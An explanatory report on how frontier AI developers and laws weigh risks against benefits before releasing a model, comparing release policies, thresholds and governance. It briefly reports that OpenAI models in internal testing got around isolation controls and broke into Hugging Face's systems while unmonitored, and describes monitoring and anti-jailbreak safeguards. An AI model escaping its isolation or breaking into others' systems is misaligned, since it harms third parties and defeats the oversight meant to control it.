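# How AI developers decide that benefits outweigh risks before releasing a capability

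## What is being decided, and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model might help an amateur make a biological weapon, or break into the computers that run a power grid. When tests find such an ability, the company has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. Many of these companies have published rules for the decision, known as frontier safety policies. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy.

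### Four ways to handle a finished model

Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's security staff could use it to find and repair flaws in the hospital's systems, but a criminal gang could use it to find the same flaws and break in. The company cannot easily remove the harmful use and keep the helpful one, because both start with finding the flaws.

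Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says defenders used the company's Claude models to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, warns that the abilities that help defenders can also help criminals steal passwords and speed up attacks.

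The company could keep the model internal, so that only its own staff use it. This keeps it from outside attackers, but also from outside defenders. A thief might still copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. The model might also do damage without being stolen. OpenAI describes internal hacking tests in which its models got around the controls isolating them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

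In a restricted release, the company gives the model only to users it has vetted, or only for purposes it has approved. In a general release, it opens the model to the public through an app or a paid interface, and can still filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot take them back. People can then study the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, and they can also remove its safeguards.

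Real releases can mix these forms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release of the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features. Companies also change their release plans. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that at the end of November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

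The form of release matters because it changes the size of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the danger depends on what safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

### From a test result to a published argument

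Testers usually try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. If 5 amateurs in 100 can break into a practice network using a search engine, and 30 in 100 can do it with the model, the uplift is 25 percentage points. The figure depends heavily on which other tools people can use when they don't have the model. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological weapons, which METR quotes, compares the model with the tools people had in 2021, so newer AI models do not count as tools people already have.

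A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger protection. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

Crossing a threshold obliges the company to add safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, but does not in itself rule out release. A typical safeguard is a smaller AI model that reads every request and blocks requests for help with an attack. Companies tend to layer several safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers: control over who gets access, instant filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to "jailbreaks", the tricks users find to get past the other layers (Anthropic, 2026).

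Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, the one that gets through is part of the residual risk, and so is the chance that a thief runs a stolen copy of the model without the filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the usual policy as two thresholds in sequence. The company first checks whether the model can do anything dangerous. If it can, the company then checks whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release.

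To support a "yes" at that point, a company can write a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for use in a particular setting. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the flaw-finding model, the objective might be that the model gives amateurs no real help with attacks. The argument would be that the filters block such help, and the evidence would be that hired testers spent weeks trying to get past them and failed. The scope would be the company's own app. The same argument would fail for an open-weight release, because users can remove the filters. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but AI companies mostly do not yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier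 AI training*, from September 2026, treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

The public normally gets a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic admitted it was finding it harder to rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which covers the catastrophic risks of all its released models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this report appears every three to six months rather than with each new model.

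### A risk ceiling or a net-benefit test

Once a company knows the residual risk, it must decide what to do about it. It can ask whether the risk is below a set level. If that is the only test, the company's policy contains a risk ceiling, and no benefit, however large, can justify exceeding it. Or the company can ask whether the benefits of release justify the risk, which is a net-benefit test. A written answer to that question is a risk-benefit determination.

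The answers can differ, as this example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model called Lockpick can cause only one kind of harm, a cyberattack costing $50 billion. Expected harm is the chance of the attack multiplied by its cost, so a chance of 20 in 10,000 per year gives an expected harm of $100 million per year. The benefit is the money that defenders save by repairing flaws.

| Form of release | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
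|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | 1 in 10,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| Restricted | 2 in 10,000 | $10 million | $600 million | $590 million |
| General, with safeguards | 20 in 10,000 | $100 million | $1,000 million | $900 million |
| Open-weight | 200 in 10,000 | $1,000 million | $1,200 million | $200 million |

If the company's risk ceiling is 10 in 10,000, it may keep Lockpick internal or give it to vetted users. It may not release Lockpick generally, even with the $900 million surplus, because general release carries twice the permitted risk.

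Every option in the table easily passes a net-benefit test, including general release and an open-weight release at twenty times the ceiling. The test is therefore weak if the company applies it to one option at a time, so the company has to compare the options with each other. Moving from restricted to general release adds $400 million of benefit and $90 million of expected harm, which looks worthwhile. Going on to open weights does not, because it adds $200 million of benefit and $900 million of expected harm.

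The disagreement can also go the other way. Suppose hospitals and banks already own a tool that finds nearly all the same flaws. The benefit of a restricted release might then drop to $4 million while the expected harm stays at $10 million. Releasing Lockpick would do more harm than good, even though it would still be well under the ceiling.

Which test is better depends partly on whether expected harm is a good measure of risk. By that measure, a small chance of a $50 billion disaster counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would not accept that trade, particularly if the disaster would harm people other than those who gain from the model, and this is a reason to want a ceiling. The case for weighing benefits is that holding a model back also harms people, because attackers enter their systems through flaws that defenders would have repaired if they had the model.

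In practice, nobody can fill in the table. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of risk from frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that existing numbers often come from consulting experts because there is little historical data. It also leaves open how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and says that answering that question needs public debate as well as technical work.

### Absolute and marginal risk

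Both tests need a figure for risk, which can be counted in two ways. Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses, or that all similar models pose together, regardless of what other developers have released. Marginal risk is only what the model adds to the risk from existing tools and other developers' models.

Suppose the chance of the $50 billion attack is 50 in 10,000 per year before any model like Lockpick exists, and that a general release of Lockpick, as the only such model, would raise it to 70 in 10,000. Lockpick's absolute risk is the difference, 20 in 10,000, as in the table. If a rival has already released a similar model, the chance already stands at 70 in 10,000. Most criminals who would have used Lockpick are using the rival's model, so releasing Lockpick raises the chance only to 72 in 10,000. Its marginal risk is therefore 2 in 10,000. Under its ceiling of 10 in 10,000,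 the company can release Lockpick if the ceiling applies to marginal risk, but not if it applies to absolute risk.

If ten more companies reason in the same way, and each adds another 2 in 10,000, the yearly chance rises to 92 in 10,000. Each company stays well below the ceiling, but together with Lockpick and the rival's model they add 42 in 10,000, more than four times what the ceiling allows. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". The alternative is to measure every model against a fixed date, but the Forum says a careful developer could then fall behind while others carry on with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has now committed to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is fairly small.

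### How the policies developed

The early policies leaned towards ceilings. Weighing benefits openly came later, and mainly from Anthropic.

- September 2023: Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later put it.
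- December 2023: OpenAI followed with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* dates to that month.
- May 2024: At a summit on AI in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined them later, by METR's count.
- March to May 2025: Anthropic revised its policy twice, adding a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and narrowing the list of thieves its security had to stop. In between, OpenAI issued a second version of its framework. As Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported, it no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It did keep a ceiling: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of models above its "High" threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized"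 the risks.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 and introduced Risk Reports, each with a written risk-benefit determination. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, points out that the reports give Anthropic a way to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to go ahead.

Anthropic's older policy promised to keep absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because it had come to think that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful developers might set the pace and leave the world less safe. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page in early December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's rules are also due to change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*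 (2026) said that the company needed to go beyond its existing framework, with safeguards that cover training as well as release.

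## What each developer's written policy requires before release

A frontier safety policy can contain a risk ceiling, a net-benefit test or both, and the largest developers differ in which they use. OpenAI has a ceiling and does not consider benefits in its release test. Anthropic had a ceiling until February 2026 and now promises a written finding on whether benefits justify the risks. Microsoft's 2025 policy contains both. None of these companies has published a method for measuring benefits and risks on the same scale, so the wording of their policies determines release decisions less than it first appears to.

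### Anthropic's written finding

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must use every Risk Report to name the ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe and explain how it chose them. It must also give test results for each model and describe the safeguards and how well they work. For each danger, it must assess the absolute risk that remains and say whether it believes it has crossed a capability threshold. It must then give an overall assessment, followed by a risk-benefit determination that explains "whether, and if so why," it believes the benefits justify the risks.

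The part on risk can be long. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has more than sixty pages on the single danger that a model with serious responsibilities turns out to have harmful aims. Anthropic splits the argument into eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and discusses how the assessment might be wrong.

The policy has far less on benefits. Anthropic says it means benefits to the world, not to the company, but it doesn't list which ones count or explain how to estimate them. It also doesn't promise to compare a general release with a restricted one, and a net-benefit test is weak without that comparison. The policy doesn't specify what happens if Anthropic decides that a model's benefits don't justify its risks. Except in some special cases that depend on what rivals are doing, it wouldn't oblige Anthropic to withhold the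 model.

Anthropic is more specific about benefits in one situation. It must discuss the benefits of keeping its models available or building stronger ones if it judges industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to that risk. Those benefits can include its ability to contribute to safety research and government policy, which is hard for an outsider to check.

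The finding also doesn't have to come before a release. Each Risk Report describes the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not come for six months. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model in between, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but it doesn't have to discuss the benefits.

Thresholds still matter under version 3.4. The policy has four of them:

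- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of that kind;
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating research, above all research on AI itself.

None of the four thresholds is about cyberattacks. Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, could be the best hacking tool in the world without crossing any of them. The four are the minimum a Risk Report must cover, so Anthropic may include hacking, but the policy doesn't require it.

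For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two are nearly the same for the first threshold. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters, vetting for users who need exemptions from them, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. It expects these protections to meet its recommended industry standard, which calls for a strong argument that amateurs will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't guarantee that the protections will always meet that standard, so the policy keeps a minimum level of safeguards without setting a maximum level of risk.

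### From a promise to stop to a promise to explain

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force until February 2026, a model that crossed a threshold needed the matching safeguards before Anthropic could go on, however useful the model was. In the original 2023 version, as GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

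A footnote in version 2.2 made an exception to the rule. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk for the world, but it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk. This emergency exception was an early form of the present policy.

Anthropic now describes the old rule as the wrong answer to a collective action problem, where each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. Take a hypothetical case in which five companies build similar models. The careful one adds 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and each of the other four adds 20 in 10,000, for a total of 82. If the careful company stops and the others don't change, the total falls to 80. But suppose its research, example and advice to governments had been holding the others back, and without it each of them rises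 to 22. Stopping then increases the total risk to 88 in 10,000.

How much stopping helps depends on that drift. If the other four stay at 20, it helps a little, and if the careful company's own models were pushing its rivals to move faster, it helps a lot. Amodei argues that a careful company does have a good influence on its rivals. He says that when new recruits told other companies they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in the practice. GovAI offers stronger evidence, noting that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Yet Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Anthropic changed the rule in advance of the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, and says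 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the policy as an explicit commitment and told the commenter to hold the company to it. One participant made an exception for Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, whose comments had seemed consistent over time. Another disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

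The charge is strong because a promise to stop is only useful when stopping would hurt the developer. Anthropic's promise was meant to withstand competition, so an employee who relied on it when joining the company, or a lawmaker who relied on it when holding off on regulation, had reason to expect it to hold.

In version 3.1 of its policy, issued in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy doesn't require it. Amodei says the company would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely, though he considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported in November is evidence that Anthropic uses this freedom.

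This answers the fear that Anthropic would never stop, but not the complaint that it is no longer required to. Under version 2.2, outsiders could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, and a release without them broke the rule. Under version 3.4, they can complain that a report is late, incomplete or badly argued. But Anthropic must now state the overall risk, disclose every redaction and publish a roadmap of safety goals. It calls these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and promises to grade itself on them.

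#### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had determined that it met its threshold for automated AI research, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this judgment on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

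Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly largely because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9, a doubled year would bring a gain of about 9 × 9 = 81. Since July 2026, Anthropic has excluded the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much, because progress would then not be accelerating.

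Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI development. To continue past it, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security good enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing its model weights. Version 3.4 lists security of roughly that strength in the column for the whole industry. The commitments in Anthropic's own column are substantial, but none is a condition for the next release. Anthropic promises to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, test its models for harmful tendencies, and get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. It must also report on all of this and submit the reports to outside review.

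Anthropic may add a rule on the pace of AI research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap describes pace as a separate problem from the release of dangerous models and includes a plan for a policy framework on it by mid-January 2027.

### OpenAI's ceiling

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. It may not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, but this requirement does not cover models it keeps internal. At the Critical level, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

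In biology, a model is rated High if it gives a person with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated Critical if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of engineering a threat through laboratory equipment without human help. In cybersecurity, a model that can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws may be rated High. A model is rated Critical if it can do this across many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at that level.

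OpenAI has sometimes applied the levels before it was sure a model had reached them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores by the company's models on practice hacking contests rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. The company decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High level.

The weak point of the Preparedness Framework is that it gives no probability below which the risk of the harm it is meant to prevent counts as "sufficiently" small. It defines that harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If Lockpick had a 20 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $50 billion attack, nobody could tell from the framework whether OpenAI was allowed to release it. OpenAI's leaders decide case by case, on the advice of an internal safety group.

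If a policy requires the remaining risk to be sufficiently small but doesn't define how small, a decision-maker who thinks a model will save many lives may be readier to conclude that the model meets the requirement. Under Anthropic's policy, that reasoning should appear in the risk-benefit determination, but under OpenAI's it can affect the decision without anyone having to write it down. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also provides for the case where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the amount of risk OpenAI accepts may change for reasons other than the model itself.

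#### A second rulebook for regulators

In 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets its legal duties. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document applies parts of it to particular laws.

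OpenAI's release rule also sets a maximum acceptable risk. If the residual risk is above it, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes a justification, which must include the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. For Lockpick, one such condition might be the discovery of a trick that reliably defeats its filters.

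When judging risk, OpenAI considers the probability and scale of harm and leaves a safety margin. It may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it can't rule that out. It assumes that tests show the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It describes three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets no tiers for manipulation because it is still working out how to assess that danger.

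The new framework also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A $2 billion cyberattack would therefore count only under the new framework. OpenAI says the definitions may differ because the Preparedness Framework reflects its own practices and is not tied to legal thresholds.

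Benefits appear in the introduction, where OpenAI says that capable models create significant ones. They don't appear in the test for accepting risk.

#### What has come of the rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company believes that the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The framework mainly governs release, but an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before any decision on release. Nobody was monitoring it at the time because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

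A new OpenAI rule, which took effect immediately, requires continuous monitoring whenever the company uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. The monitoring system checks signals inside the model as it produces each piece of text and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. eWeek reported that OpenAI was also tightening the isolation of its research systems and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

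In its September guidelines, OpenAI said companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that include isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them while staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release.

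OpenAI had not published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by early December. The parts it has made public add duties during training and internal use but don't change the release rule. OpenAI must still sufficiently minimize the risk before it releases a finished model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers published their positions in 2025. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording is better evidence of how each company has reasoned than of what it requires today.

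Microsoft came closest to combining the two tests. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which is unrelated to OpenAI's document of the same name, Microsoft rated dangerous abilities from low to critical. Before releasing a model with such an ability, staff had to show that safeguards had reduced the risk to low or medium and that "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk". With the invented figures for Lockpick and a ceiling of 10 in 10,000, this rule would block a general release because the risk would be too high. If defenders already had a similar tool, it would block even a restricted release because the marginal benefits would be too small. Microsoft didn't explain how to measure those benefits.

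In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said that by considering "both benefits and risks" it could keep the advantages of AI while "maintaining an appropriate level of risk". But its rules covered only risk and gave no way of weighing benefits against it. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack unless safeguards reduced the danger to a moderate level. It would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not prevent this. A model that merely matched an existing tool would not count as uniquely enabling an attack.

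The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allowed general release of a model that had reached one of the company's misuse thresholds only if a safety case showed that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The first version, from 2024, acknowledged that safeguards can slow innovation and limit access, and that the company had to strike a balance. Neither version set out a way to calculate that balance or required a finding on it.

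xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only one of the four to put a number on its ceiling. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it set a limit for dangerous requests: a system ready for release should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of them. Outsiders can check a rule like this, which is more than can be said for "sufficiently minimized". It measures how often a filter fails, though, and not how much harm follows. If the model knows nothing useful about weapons, answering 1 request in 20 may be harmless. If it can guide an amateur through every step, the same rate could be disastrous, since an attacker can simply ask again. The framework didn't offer a method for adjusting the limit to a model's benefits.

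### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on release, and Meta declined to sign.

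Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, a company must explain in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it must leave a safety margin. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, it can use other criteria but must justify them. Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

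This is a limit on risk, and neither measure includes a way for benefits to offset a risk above it. A company that signed the code therefore has to do more than find that benefits justify the risks. Anthropic might conclude in a Risk Report that a dangerous model does more good than harm, but the code would still require it to find the risks acceptable before putting the model on the European market. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the code closely, including its tiers, safety margins and written justification.

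The code doesn't set the maximum acceptable risk, however. Each company proposes its own criteria, and the European Commission's AI Office can question them. A company could try to include benefits in its definition of "acceptable", but it would have to defend that definition openly, and the code's preference for tiers based on ability would make benefits hard to include.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known as SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must describe their thresholds and safeguards, and explain how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, and it neither requires nor forbids weighing benefits. A company could adopt a risk ceiling, a net-benefit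 test or some other standard, and the state could fine it for not following the framework it published.

SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about Anthropic's broken promise, since a company that ignores its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary. Anthropic says it handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its promise to publish a risk-benefit determination may have no legal force in California.

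### The clauses compared

| Policy or law | Type | Condition for release | Role of benefits | Method of weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Ceiling | Required safeguards in place, with an exception if a rival goes ahead without them | None | None needed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Explicit net-benefit finding | Minimum safeguards for some dangers; no general limit on risk | Risk Report must say whether and why they justify the risks | None given |
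| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Ceiling | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | None stated | None given |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Ceiling | Residual risk within acceptable levels | None in the release test | None given |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Ceiling | Safety case shows an acceptable level of risk | None in the release test | None given |
| Meta (2025) | Ceiling, with benefits considered | Risk reduced to a moderate level | Mentioned as a general aim | None given |
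| Microsoft (2025) | Ceiling and explicit net-benefit finding | Risk reduced to low or medium | Marginal benefits must outweigh residual risk | None given |
| xAI (2025) | Ceiling with a number | Fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous requests answered | None in the numerical limit | None given |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Ceiling set by each company | Company finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has justified | Cannot offset an unacceptable risk | None given |
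| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Disclosure | Company follows its own published framework | Left to the company | None given |

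## Who prepares the case, who decides and who can object

Most policies leave terms such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently minimized" undefined, so the outcome depends heavily on who applies them. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, employees prepare the case for a release and senior people at the company decide. Boards and outside bodies can sometimes intervene, but a release rarely has to wait for them.

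### Anthropic's two deciders

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff who specialise in the relevant dangers assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues comment on the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive, Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release.

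Sending the comments along with the report gives dissent some protection. If a staff biologist thinks a weapons test was too easy, that objection should reach the two deciders, and later the board, even if the drafters rejected it.

The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it, and these jobs could conflict. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder has the standing to stop a release, but also owns shares that gain value when releases succeed. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

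The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision after it has been made, and then receive the report and the staff comments. Their explicit approval is needed only if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other developers' models already pose. Because Risk Reports come months apart, they may get these documents long after a model has gone on sale.

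Employees can object too. At least 200 of them see the unredacted report. Until July 2026 all staff with regular clearance did, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they can take it to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy update that added a way for staff to ask informally about possible breaches.

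These channels are for breaches of the policy. An employee who believes that Anthropic followed the policy but misjudged the balance of risk and benefit can comment on the draft, but has no formal appeal. The employee could still go public, since Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would elect a growing share of its directors and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. Their independence is limited because a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without their consent.

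Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, gave the Trust more influence over Risk Reports. The Trust can now request an outside review of all or part of a report, and Anthropic must carry one out. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the trustees regularly on training, test results and safeguards.

Suppose the trustees doubt Anthropic's claim that the filters on Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finding model, stop amateurs from using it for attacks, and they request a review. Anthropic proposes reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and the Trust accepts or rejects them. The reviewers receive a nearly complete report within a week of the board and the Trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. If they find the filters weak and their review is public, anyone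 can read their reasons. But Lockpick may have been on sale the whole time, and Anthropic doesn't have to withdraw it.

Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. For now, unless the Trust requests one, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. The Trust is one of the parties that can declare that the public version leaves out this much.

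The Trust still has no vote on an ordinary release and can't delay one while a review is under way. It also can't protect its new powers, because the board must consult it before changing the policy but doesn't need its agreement. Its greatest power is over the choice of directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive, but using that power to object to a single model would be slow and drastic.

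### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, two documents go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests, which the group uses to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by human experts. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the remaining risk.

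The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and formally accepts any remaining risk.

The group is in a weak position to resist a launch. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Under the framework, leadership can also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it didn't name the members, so outsiders would have struggled to notice if someone who opposed a launch lost their place. OpenAI does document the group's reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation.

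The stronger check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Altman originally led the committee but left it in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the change seemed to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs the committee. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government's AI testing body.

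OpenAI agreed to the committee's present powers in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the agreements, notes that OpenAI's business must consider only its mission when making safety and security decisions. In principle, directors may not use shareholder profit as a reason to approve a risky model.

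On paper, OpenAI's safety committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's Trust has over ordinary ones. But the framework lets a release go ahead without the committee's approval, so the committee has to notice a problem and choose to act. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the committee could request delays but declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has used this power to change any decision.

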